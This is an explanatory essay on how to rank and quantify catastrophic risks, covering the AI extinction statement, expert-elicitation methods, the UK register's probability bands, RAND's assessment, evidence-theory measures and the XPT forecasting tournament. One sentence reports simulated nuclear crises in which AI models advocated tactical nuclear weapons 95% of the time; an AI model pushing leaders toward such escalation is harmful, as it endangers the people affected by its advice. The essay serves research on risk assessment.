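The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war. It names the three threats without ranking them or giving probabilities.

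The organisers kept the statement short because they thought that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI, and they wanted everyone to know how many experts shared that concern. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Martin Hellman, who had deliberately understated the probability of nuclear war, also signed. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% could sign the same sentence, and some of them would probably not have signed one that included a figure.

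The disadvantage of leaving out probabilities is that readers can mistake a shared priority for a claim that the risks are equally large. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement itself doesn't compare the size of the two risks. A signatory could think extinction from AI much less likely than nuclear war and still want both to be priorities, because extinction would be worse.

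### Ranking by deliberation

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more careful way to rank threats. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) complained that earlier exercises had described risks inconsistently and that nobody had checked whether the rankings were valid or repeatable. In their method, experts define the risks, choose the attributes that matter and describe every risk on a standard summary sheet. Groups, which can be ordinary members of the public, then use the sheets to rank the risks in a structured exercise. To test the method, the researchers invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks.

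Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the deliberative method with 218 risk managers, who ranked risks in two ways. In the holistic procedure, they considered each risk as a whole and put the risks in order. The multiattribute procedure calculated an order from how much they thought each attribute of a risk mattered. The two rankings matched reasonably well for both individuals and groups, which suggests that they were more than passing impressions. Different people also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most.

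This is good evidence that people can agree on an order without agreeing on the reasons for it. But the trial concerned a school, and researchers have plenty of records of school accidents and illnesses. Consistency and agreement were also lower for a set of "high-variance" risks. If variance has its usual meaning here, the spread of possible outcomes, this suggests that rankings of global catastrophes would be less reliable too, because such catastrophes will probably cause no deaths in a given year but could cause billions.

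Researchers later tried the method on homeland security. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations*, a RAND report, compared the resulting rankings with those from a nationally representative survey that relied on quick, intuitive reactions. The deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias.

*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how officials at the US Department of Homeland Security tried to find the threats that stood out from a very mixed set, which included the spread of pests and invasive species. They had too little time to score every threat on several weighted attributes, so the obvious alternative was to rank each threat as a whole. But a ranking alone would not have shown how large any threat was, so they set out to extend the method.

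### Why an order can be easier to agree on

Two people can disagree about the probability of every threat and still rank the threats in the same order. Suppose one official puts three equally harmful threats at 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and a colleague puts them at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten on each threat, but their rankings are identical, so they can start work on the top threat without settling the argument, though they will still disagree about how much to spend on it.

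Lists also need less data and less time. The World Economic Forum covered 33 risks with one questionnaire, whereas Karger's team spent about six months on definitions alone. People may find ranking easier, too. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), respondents chose nine risks from 37 and put them in order. A risk earned nine points for each first place, eight for each second place and so on. The Forum said it used ranking instead of a rating scale so that people could answer "with more confidence". Greater confidence does not necessarily make answers more accurate, however, and by the 2026 edition the Forum was using a rating scale again.

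The other attraction of a list is that readers are more likely to take a rank such as "fourth" as a judgement than a figure such as "0.38%", which they may assume somebody calculated.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against the numbers

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the worry about false precision in their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the release of open AI models because of a probability estimate, for example, someone must be able to explain where the estimate came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could try to justify a number to a sceptic by induction, deduction or subjective judgement, but that all three fail for extinction from AI.

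**Induction** means estimating from a set of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. Political events are harder to classify. A country leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For AI, forecasters have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that AI differs from other events in degree, since no event has a perfectly clear reference class.

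**Deduction** means calculating the probability from a reliable model. This partly works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, because the unknowns concern technology and governance. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than those behind the asteroid estimate. The assumption also has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such a system.

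**Subjective** estimates remain, and Narayanan and Kapoor call these "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of superforecasters ranged from almost zero to 1%. The top of the experts' range was therefore at least a hundred times the bottom of the superforecasters', although participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons, one of which was that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everybody. They found nothing that made such speculation more credible than anyone else's.

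A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that standard scoring rules barely penalize exaggeration of very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event gets 1%. The second forecaster therefore exaggerates on only about one question in a hundred, and each exaggeration barely changes the score. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster comes out ahead, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score.

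These enormous numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 80,000 forecasts would be enough under the Brier score. Only about 800 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. The exaggerating forecaster would expect eight of those 800 events to happen, and about four would. Researchers could therefore catch someone who doubles small risks. To catch someone who turns one in a million into one in 10,000, they would need tens of thousands of questions about comparably rare events, and even those events would be nothing like human extinction.

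Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules can also raise estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a figure near the top of the plausible range.

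They see a use for forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects, which people can check, and they don't object to estimates of existential risk as an academic exercise. They advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would do good even if the risk were negligible. They praise the Center for AI Safety's statement for its bluntness, though they strongly disagree with its content.

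None of this supports ranked lists, because if nobody can tell whether the chance of extinction from AI is 1% or one in a million, nobody can tell whether to rank AI above or below pandemics.

### Replies to the argument

Hickman (2024) wrote *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* as a reply while working for the forecasting platform Metaculus. Hickman thinks the exact level of an estimate matters less than how it changes as evidence arrives. In December 2021, Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast did well, but the question closed within about a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for events of this kind.

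In Hickman's other example, which is about AI, one person puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%. The sceptic gives only a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives the attack an 80% chance, and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%. The figures show what each person expects and what would change their mind.

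The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand contributes by itself one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the sceptic's starting estimate. But the error, if anything, supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

Hickman also asks which range Narayanan and Kapoor mean when they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. One reader of their essay made the same point, arguing that if the evidence is too poor to support an estimate of the risk, it is also too poor to show that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that a policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

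Other writers argue that uncertainty is a reason to take a risk more seriously. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) builds on a point from Ord and colleagues (2010). When an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely improbable, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than the probability it gives. Suppose a model puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall probability is then about 0.1%, a thousand times the model's estimate.

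*X-Risk Agnosticism* applies this kind of reasoning to the total risk of existential catastrophe this century. It treats anything from about 0.1% to 5% as reasonable and leans towards 1%, but admits that these are "basically made-up numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that the numbers are made up. They quote Bostrom on the need to allow for errors in one's own assessment, and conclude from this that the resulting forecasts can only be guesses.

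The argument from model error shows that nobody is justified in dismissing a poorly understood threat, but it is much less useful for choosing between such threats because it raises the estimated probability of each one. Someone who adds 0.1% for possible error to their estimates for AI, nanotechnology and particle accelerator accidents will end up with three nearly equal risks unless they have some other reason to separate them.

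### The comparisons inside a ranking

Anyone who ranks threats by expected loss has compared their probabilities, even without giving figures. Suppose an official ranks extinction from AI, which would kill 8 billion people, above a pandemic that would kill 80 million. Extinction would kill a hundred times as many people, so the ranking is correct only if extinction from AI is more than a hundredth as likely as the pandemic. If the official also believes that the pandemic has at least a 10% chance of happening this century, the ranking is correct only if the chance of extinction from AI is above 0.1%. Ranking the pandemic first implies that extinction from AI is less than a hundredth as likely as the pandemic.

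An official can rank two threats without estimating how likely or how harmful each one is only when one threat is both more likely and more harmful than the other. Many of the difficult choices among catastrophes do not meet this condition because the worst disasters are often the least likely, a pattern that also makes Cox's risk matrices fail.

Priorities can also depend on how much people's efforts would reduce each threat, so the compilers of a ranked list have to judge this too. Bostrom counted a risk as more serious if people could do something to change its probability, and thought that humanity could safely leave the danger from hostile aliens to later generations.

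Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies have a similar limit. A policy that is cheap and useful whatever the risk needs no estimate. But suppose a restriction on AI would do economic damage equivalent to 10 million deaths and would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. With 8 billion lives at stake, the restriction is worth adopting only if the chance of extinction is above 1.25%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below that threshold, and the AI experts' median of 3% is above it. A government that adopts or rejects the restriction based on its expected effects is implicitly judging whether the chance is above 1.25%, even if it never writes down a probability.

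Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, so they could answer that a government without good evidence should not impose a restriction. That rule is workable for restrictions, but it does not help an agency divide a research budget between pandemics and AI. Neither option restricts anybody, and any division of the money favours one threat or treats them as equal.

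## Probability bands, ranges, and measures of belief and plausibility

An agency that divides a research budget between pandemics and AI needs some idea of how large each threat is, even if it doubts that anyone can defend a single figure. The UK government publishes probability bands, and a RAND assessment for the US government gives figures for some threats and describes others in words. A 2026 proposal would supplement the usual probability with Belief and Plausibility, two measures from evidence theory.

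### The UK's probability bands

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It covers 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios, from pandemics to terrorist attacks, and scores run from 1 to 5. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the likelihood bands. The example ranges for deaths and cost below come from the previous edition, the *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

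| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

These bands are more informative than "low", "medium" and "high". The limits for likelihood and for deaths both rise about fivefold at each step, so one step up in likelihood offsets one step down in deaths. For example, a 5–25% chance of 41–200 deaths and a 1–5% chance of 201–1,000 deaths both give an expected loss of about 2 to 50 deaths. A reader could therefore rank risks roughly by adding their likelihood and death scores, which would make no sense if the scores showed only order. The ranking would still be crude, because risks with the same total could differ in expected loss by a factor of 25.

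The government's impact score combines seven dimensions of harm, including deaths, essential services, the economy and the environment. The government recently raised the score for a failure of water infrastructure to 5, the same as for a pandemic, after finding that the effects on essential services would be much worse than it had thought. Readers can't tell from these scores alone which event would kill more people.

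The government scores a single version of each risk, the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible case after analysts have set aside highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and the government puts the chance of this in the next five years at 5–25%. Using the same kind of scenario throughout stops analysts from comparing a mild version of one risk with a severe version of another. But the extremes they set aside may account for most of the expected loss. If a pandemic ten times as deadly were a fifth as likely, its expected loss would be twice as large.

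The government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster, and it plots both on the same matrix. A terrorist attack with a 4% chance over two years is in the 1–5% band. At the same rate, its chance over five years would be about 10%, in the next band up.

The register also has the range compression that Cox describes, because most global catastrophes are off its scale. Its top impact band starts at about 1,000 deaths, and the government mainly counts harm within the UK, where a disaster that killed a tenth of the population would kill nearly 7 million people. The likelihood bands have a similar problem. If Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years are spread evenly across five-year periods, the risk in each period is about 0.5% from AI and 0.17% from engineered pandemics. AI would be in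 the second-lowest band and every other threat in Ord's table would be in the lowest.

The government also shows how confident it is in each risk's position on the matrix by drawing lines to other scores the risk might deserve. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the likelihood of a major digital outage could range from 1% to over 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. Such a risk could rank above or below most of the others.

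### What the UK leaves in words

The government gives no probability bands for "chronic" risks, which are long-term problems such as climate change and AI. It describes 26 of them in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* and says traditional probabilistic assessment is "less effective" for systemic, lasting problems. Officials instead combined published evidence with workshops on possible futures.

In February 2026, the Cabinet Office was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers it. The 2026 guide also classes AI as chronic, although officials consider how it could worsen other risks, such as cyberattacks. The register therefore gives a band for pandemics but not for AI,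 so the agency dividing a budget cannot use it to compare them.

Officials also disagree about when to stop using numbers. The register's 5–25% band for pandemics covers "disease X", a disease that nobody has yet identified. The UK Health Security Agency uses much the same method for health threats, but in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) it did not score disease X because it considered the method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects such a disease to resemble one of the scenarios it did score.

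### RAND's assessment for the US government

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which the research organisation RAND carried out. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered six threats and gave likelihoods only where they thought it feasible.

| Threat | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years |
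| Supervolcanic eruption | About once in 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Under 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from "negligible" to over 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure |
| Catastrophe involving AI | No figure ("deeply uncertain") |

The natural hazards are easy to compare. A supervolcanic eruption has about a 0.7% chance per century, 670 times the chance of an impact by a 3-kilometre object. But the range for nuclear war is so wide that nuclear war could be the most or the least likely event in the table.

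Willis and colleagues do not make probabilities their main result, partly because evidence is scarce. AI is new, and supervolcanic eruptions are rare and mostly prehistoric. They think even a structured elicitation would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. They also say that using probabilities to compare threats that arise from such different processes "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

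The lack of evidence is a serious problem, but the objection to comparison is weaker because it applies only to probabilities published without explanation. Willis and colleagues themselves give the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions alongside a description of what an eruption would do and how good the evidence is, and the number doesn't make the description less informative.

They replaced the risk matrix with a chart that shows how far each threat's effects would spread and how good the evidence is for managing it. They rated their confidence in some judgements as high, medium or low. They explain that low confidence means the current understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low. They recommend that governments make plans for threats that have adequate evidence, pay for research to reduce uncertainty, and adapt their planning where uncertainty will remain. This advice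 is useful for deciding what to do about each threat, but not how much money each one should get.

### Ignorance and randomness

A low confidence rating shows that an estimate is unreliable but not how unreliable. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes putting a number on ignorance. Lohn explains the idea with a die.

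Suppose you have seen only three of a die's six sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. Three questions about the next roll sound alike but have different answers:

- **How likely is a star?** One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.
- **How confident can you be of a star?** You know of one star among six sides, so the answer is 1/6.
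- **How plausible is a star?** Only two sides are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the answer is 4/6.

The answers differ because the die involves both randomness and ignorance. Which side lands face up is random, whereas what is on the hidden sides is simply unknown, and somebody could find out by looking. Risk analysts call randomness "aleatoric" uncertainty and ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty. (Willis and colleagues use the terms differently and reserve "epistemic" for things that nobody can know at present.)

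Lohn argues that ignorance is the main kind of uncertainty about AI catastrophes. For example, Kenneth Payne simulated nuclear crises in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but this result doesn't show how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI's advice.

Evidence theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book, represents ignorance separately from disbelief. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Belief in his guilt is 80%, but belief in his innocence is 0%, because an accusation from an unreliable witness is no evidence either way. The remaining 20% is ignorance. The plausibility of his guilt is 100%, because no evidence counts against it.

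### One probability, many states of evidence

Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of a catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C plus I. The triplet for a star on the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with this formula:

p = C / (C + N)

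For the die, this is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. The formula leaves out ignorance, so very different triplets can give the same probability.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The expert in the first row claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe will happen one time in four. The expert in the second row has very little evidence, which counts three to one against a catastrophe, so almost anything could still be true. An official who heard only "25%" from each would not know that the first expert sees no need for more research, while the second thinks almost every question is still unanswered.

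Lohn uses the same idea to reinterpret a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The triplets could be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the worried group and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics. Belief in extinction would then be 0.05% for both groups, and they would disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks the groups' actual arguments point to different Beliefs.

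The formula can fail for new threats. If an expert has some evidence for a catastrophe, none against it, and a great deal of ignorance, as in [0.15, 0, 0.85], the formula gives a probability of 100%. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it gives zero divided by zero. It is suitable only when there is a reasonable amount of evidence on both sides.

Lohn advises officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. The answers are C and N, respectively, and the remainder is ignorance.

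### Combining two experts

Officials usually consult more than one expert, so they need a way to combine triplets. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% confident and the other 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The combined result depends on what the analyst does with the remaining 85% and 80%.

Suppose first that neither expert admits any ignorance, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

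- Both experts expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both expect no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29

The two common methods differ only in how they treat the conflict of 0.29. Dempster's rule removes it and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. Belief is then 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042, and Plausibility is the same because no ignorance is left. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

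If the analyst treats the 85% and 80% as ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, so their evidence doesn't conflict. The remaining ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and Belief rises to 0.32.

An analyst could also treat each expert as 30% reliable, multiplying each expert's C and N by 0.3 and assigning the other 0.7 to ignorance. This gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Logarithmic pooling is another option for experts who have judged the same evidence. It works somewhat like an average, whereas the other two rules treat each expert as a source of new evidence.

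| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |

The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can lead to a Belief from 0.03 to 0.32. Most of this spread comes from the analyst's guess about what the experts meant, so Lohn wants to ask them directly. The choice of rule matters most when the experts conflict and admit no ignorance.

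Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the rule gives the same answer as ordinary probability theory for two independent experts who both started at 50%. Each expert's evidence lowered the estimate from 50%, so the combined evidence lowers it further. But few people would start at 50% for a catastrophe. If both experts had started at 1% and independent evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined probability would be about 81%. An analyst who uses Dempster's rule on experts' probabilities without asking where they started could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly twenty.

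### Objections to Belief and Plausibility

Lohn concedes that some combinations lead to paradoxes and cites Zadeh (1986), *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*. The tutorial *Zadeh Example* works through the best-known case. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Each has ruled out the other's main diagnosis, so Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain because it is the only diagnosis both consider possible.

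Yager's rule avoids this result by assigning 0.9999 to ignorance and only 0.0001 to a tumour. It also helps if the doctors admit a little ignorance at the start. If each gave 98% to the main diagnosis, 1% to a tumour and 1% to ignorance, Dempster's rule would put Belief in a tumour at only 1.5%, with 49% each for meningitis and concussion. The paradox comes largely from doctors treating a diagnosis as impossible, and ordinary probability theory would reach the same absurd answer from the same inputs. But an official who sees only a combined figure cannot tell whether something similar has happened.

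Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, and cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory. In the example of the two experts, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, which looks like an exact probability, although neither expert put the chance below 15%. *Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) gives two examples that have identical Beliefs but different probabilities under probability theory, so Belief and Plausibility can hide a difference in the underlying evidence. Pearl still accepts that the theory offers "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

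The triplets are also as hard to check as probabilities. Lohn calls both attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. They may be more accurate if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the expert's claims, as it can be with witnesses. Nobody has the data to settle this for catastrophes. Ignorance is particularly hard to score, because a catastrophe that happens or fails to happen does not show whether an expert's ignorance should have been 0.3 or 0.7.

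Lohn says the main reason to use these measures is to understand and communicate risk better, not to improve accuracy. That is a fair defence of asking experts the two extra questions, but a weaker defence of combining their answers by formula, since the result depends heavily on the analyst's choices.

### Whether Belief and Plausibility can rank threats

Suppose two threats, X and Y, would do equal harm. X is well studied and has the triplet [0.02, 0.9, 0.08]. Y is new and has the triplet [0.001, 0.3, 0.699]. These figures are invented.

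| Measure | X | Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 2% | 0.1% | X |
| Plausibility | 10% | 70% | Y |
| Lohn's formula | 2.2% | 0.3% | X |
| Ignorance split equally | 6% | 35% | Y |

The order of X and Y depends on the measure. An official who ranks one threat above another only when its Belief exceeds the other's Plausibility cannot rank X and Y. This cautious rule, one of several that *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews, leaves many pairs of threats unranked, as do overlapping probability bands.

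Other rules always produce a ranking, but they need an extra assumption about ignorance. For example, an official can choose a degree of pessimism, which sets how much weight Plausibility gets relative to Belief. In this example, Y ranks first if Plausibility gets more than about 3% of the weight. The evidence about X and Y doesn't show what the weight should be.

The alternative in the last row of the table, the pignistic rule, splits ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. The theorist Philippe Smets defended it partly because it protects people from sets of bets that are certain to lose. The result is an ordinary probability, so the official again has a single number for each threat. That number also depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes, as *On rho in a Decision-Theoretic Apparatus of Dempster-Shafer Theory* points out. With two outcomes, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe",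 the figure for Y is 35%. If the analyst separates extinction from lesser catastrophes, there are three outcomes, two of them bad, and the chance of either kind of catastrophe rises to 47%.

Ranking by Plausibility would be a poor way to set priorities, because it favors threats that nobody has studied. Such a threat has almost no evidence against it, so its Plausibility is close to 100%, however far-fetched it is. Lohn expects "alarmingly large" Plausibilities for AI and thinks they may lead to more aggressive policy. But particle accelerator accidents would also have a high Plausibility if physicists had not worked out why they are so unlikely. Ranking by Belief has the opposite fault, since a new threat would stay at the bottom of the list until much of the evidence had arrived.

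Some decisions do not require a ranking. For example, the restriction on AI is worth its cost only if the chance of extinction is above 1.25%. If the official is willing to treat Belief and Plausibility as lower and upper limits on that chance, a Belief above 1.25% is enough to adopt the restriction and a Plausibility below 1.25% is enough to reject it. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the threshold lies between the two, so the official cannot decide without more evidence or an assumption about ignorance.

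The gap between Belief and Plausibility may be more useful for deciding what kind of work to fund. It is 8 percentage points for X and about 70 for Y, so an official might fund preparations against X and research into Y, much as Willis and colleagues recommend. The official would still need to judge whether research could narrow the gap for Y, and at what cost.

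## Why superforecasters and domain experts disagree about extinction

The probabilities an official gets can depend heavily on whom the official asks. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups spent four months reading one another's arguments, with cash prizes for good explanations, but few people changed their minds.

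### Who took part

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. The organisers invited superforecasters personally and through an online forum for superforecasters. To find experts, they wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change, and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Research assistants judged which applicants counted as experts, and the organisers took more AI specialists than climate specialists because the tournament had more questions about AI.

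Published accounts disagree about how many of the 169 participants belonged to each group. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but a table in the same article lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of the tournament's working paper with its journal version, quotes the journal version as saying that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished all four stages. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Together, these figures fit 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but not the reverse.

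Neither group was a random sample. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts were a convenience sample of people willing to work on a four-month project. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised the experts' estimates. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts did not take part because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

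### The four stages and the payments

Each stage gave participants more to read before they revised their forecasts:

1. Participants made their forecasts privately.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields.
3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts.

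All participants answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as AI spending, and could answer more. They had to explain their forecasts, and together they wrote more than 5 million words.

Slow feedback of the kind Karger and colleagues describe makes it difficult to pay people for accuracy, so the organisers used different payments for different questions. For short-run questions, they set money aside to pay the most accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score when they report what they really believe. To reward persuasion, they paid cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations teammates voted most useful.

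The long-run questions used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say and earned more the closer they came. Karger and his collaborators had tested the idea on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. They paid one group for accuracy and a second for matching the forecasts of superforecasters, and gave a third no incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

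The method depends on whose forecasts people have to predict. Karger says that someone guessing a random New Yorker's view on a complicated subject might just answer 50%. The test also provides little evidence about forecasts that run to 2100. The tournament's best-known medians come from a separate question, in which people stated their own beliefs and were not paid for accuracy.

### The ranked lists that follow from the medians

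The table gives the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. The expert figure for each threat comes from specialists in that threat, while the expert figure for extinction from any cause comes from all the experts.

| Cause of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
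| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 1 |

Both groups would rank AI first, nuclear war second and non-human causes third among these three threats. The ranking would not show that the experts thought extinction from AI eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

The agreement may not extend to engineered pandemics. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear war. People in the effective altruism movement usually rank engineered pandemics above nuclear war, as Ord does, and many of the experts had some connection with the movement. So the experts could easily have ranked engineered pandemics second.

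The two groups would rank the causes of catastrophe differently. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons, at 4%, ahead of AI. The AI experts put an AI catastrophe at 12%, and the experts almost certainly ranked AI first. For nuclear war to rank higher, they would have had to put it above 12%, and the two risks together would then exceed their 20% total for all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the groups were closer on nuclear war than on other topics, which would be odd if the experts' estimate were three times the superforecasters'.

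The superforecasters' own lists for the two outcomes differ lower down as well as in the order of nuclear weapons and AI.

| Threat | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% (1st) | 0.074% (2nd) |
| AI | 2.13% (2nd) | 0.38% (1st) |
| Natural pathogens | 1% (3rd) | 0.0018% (5th) |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% (4th) | 0.01% (3rd) |
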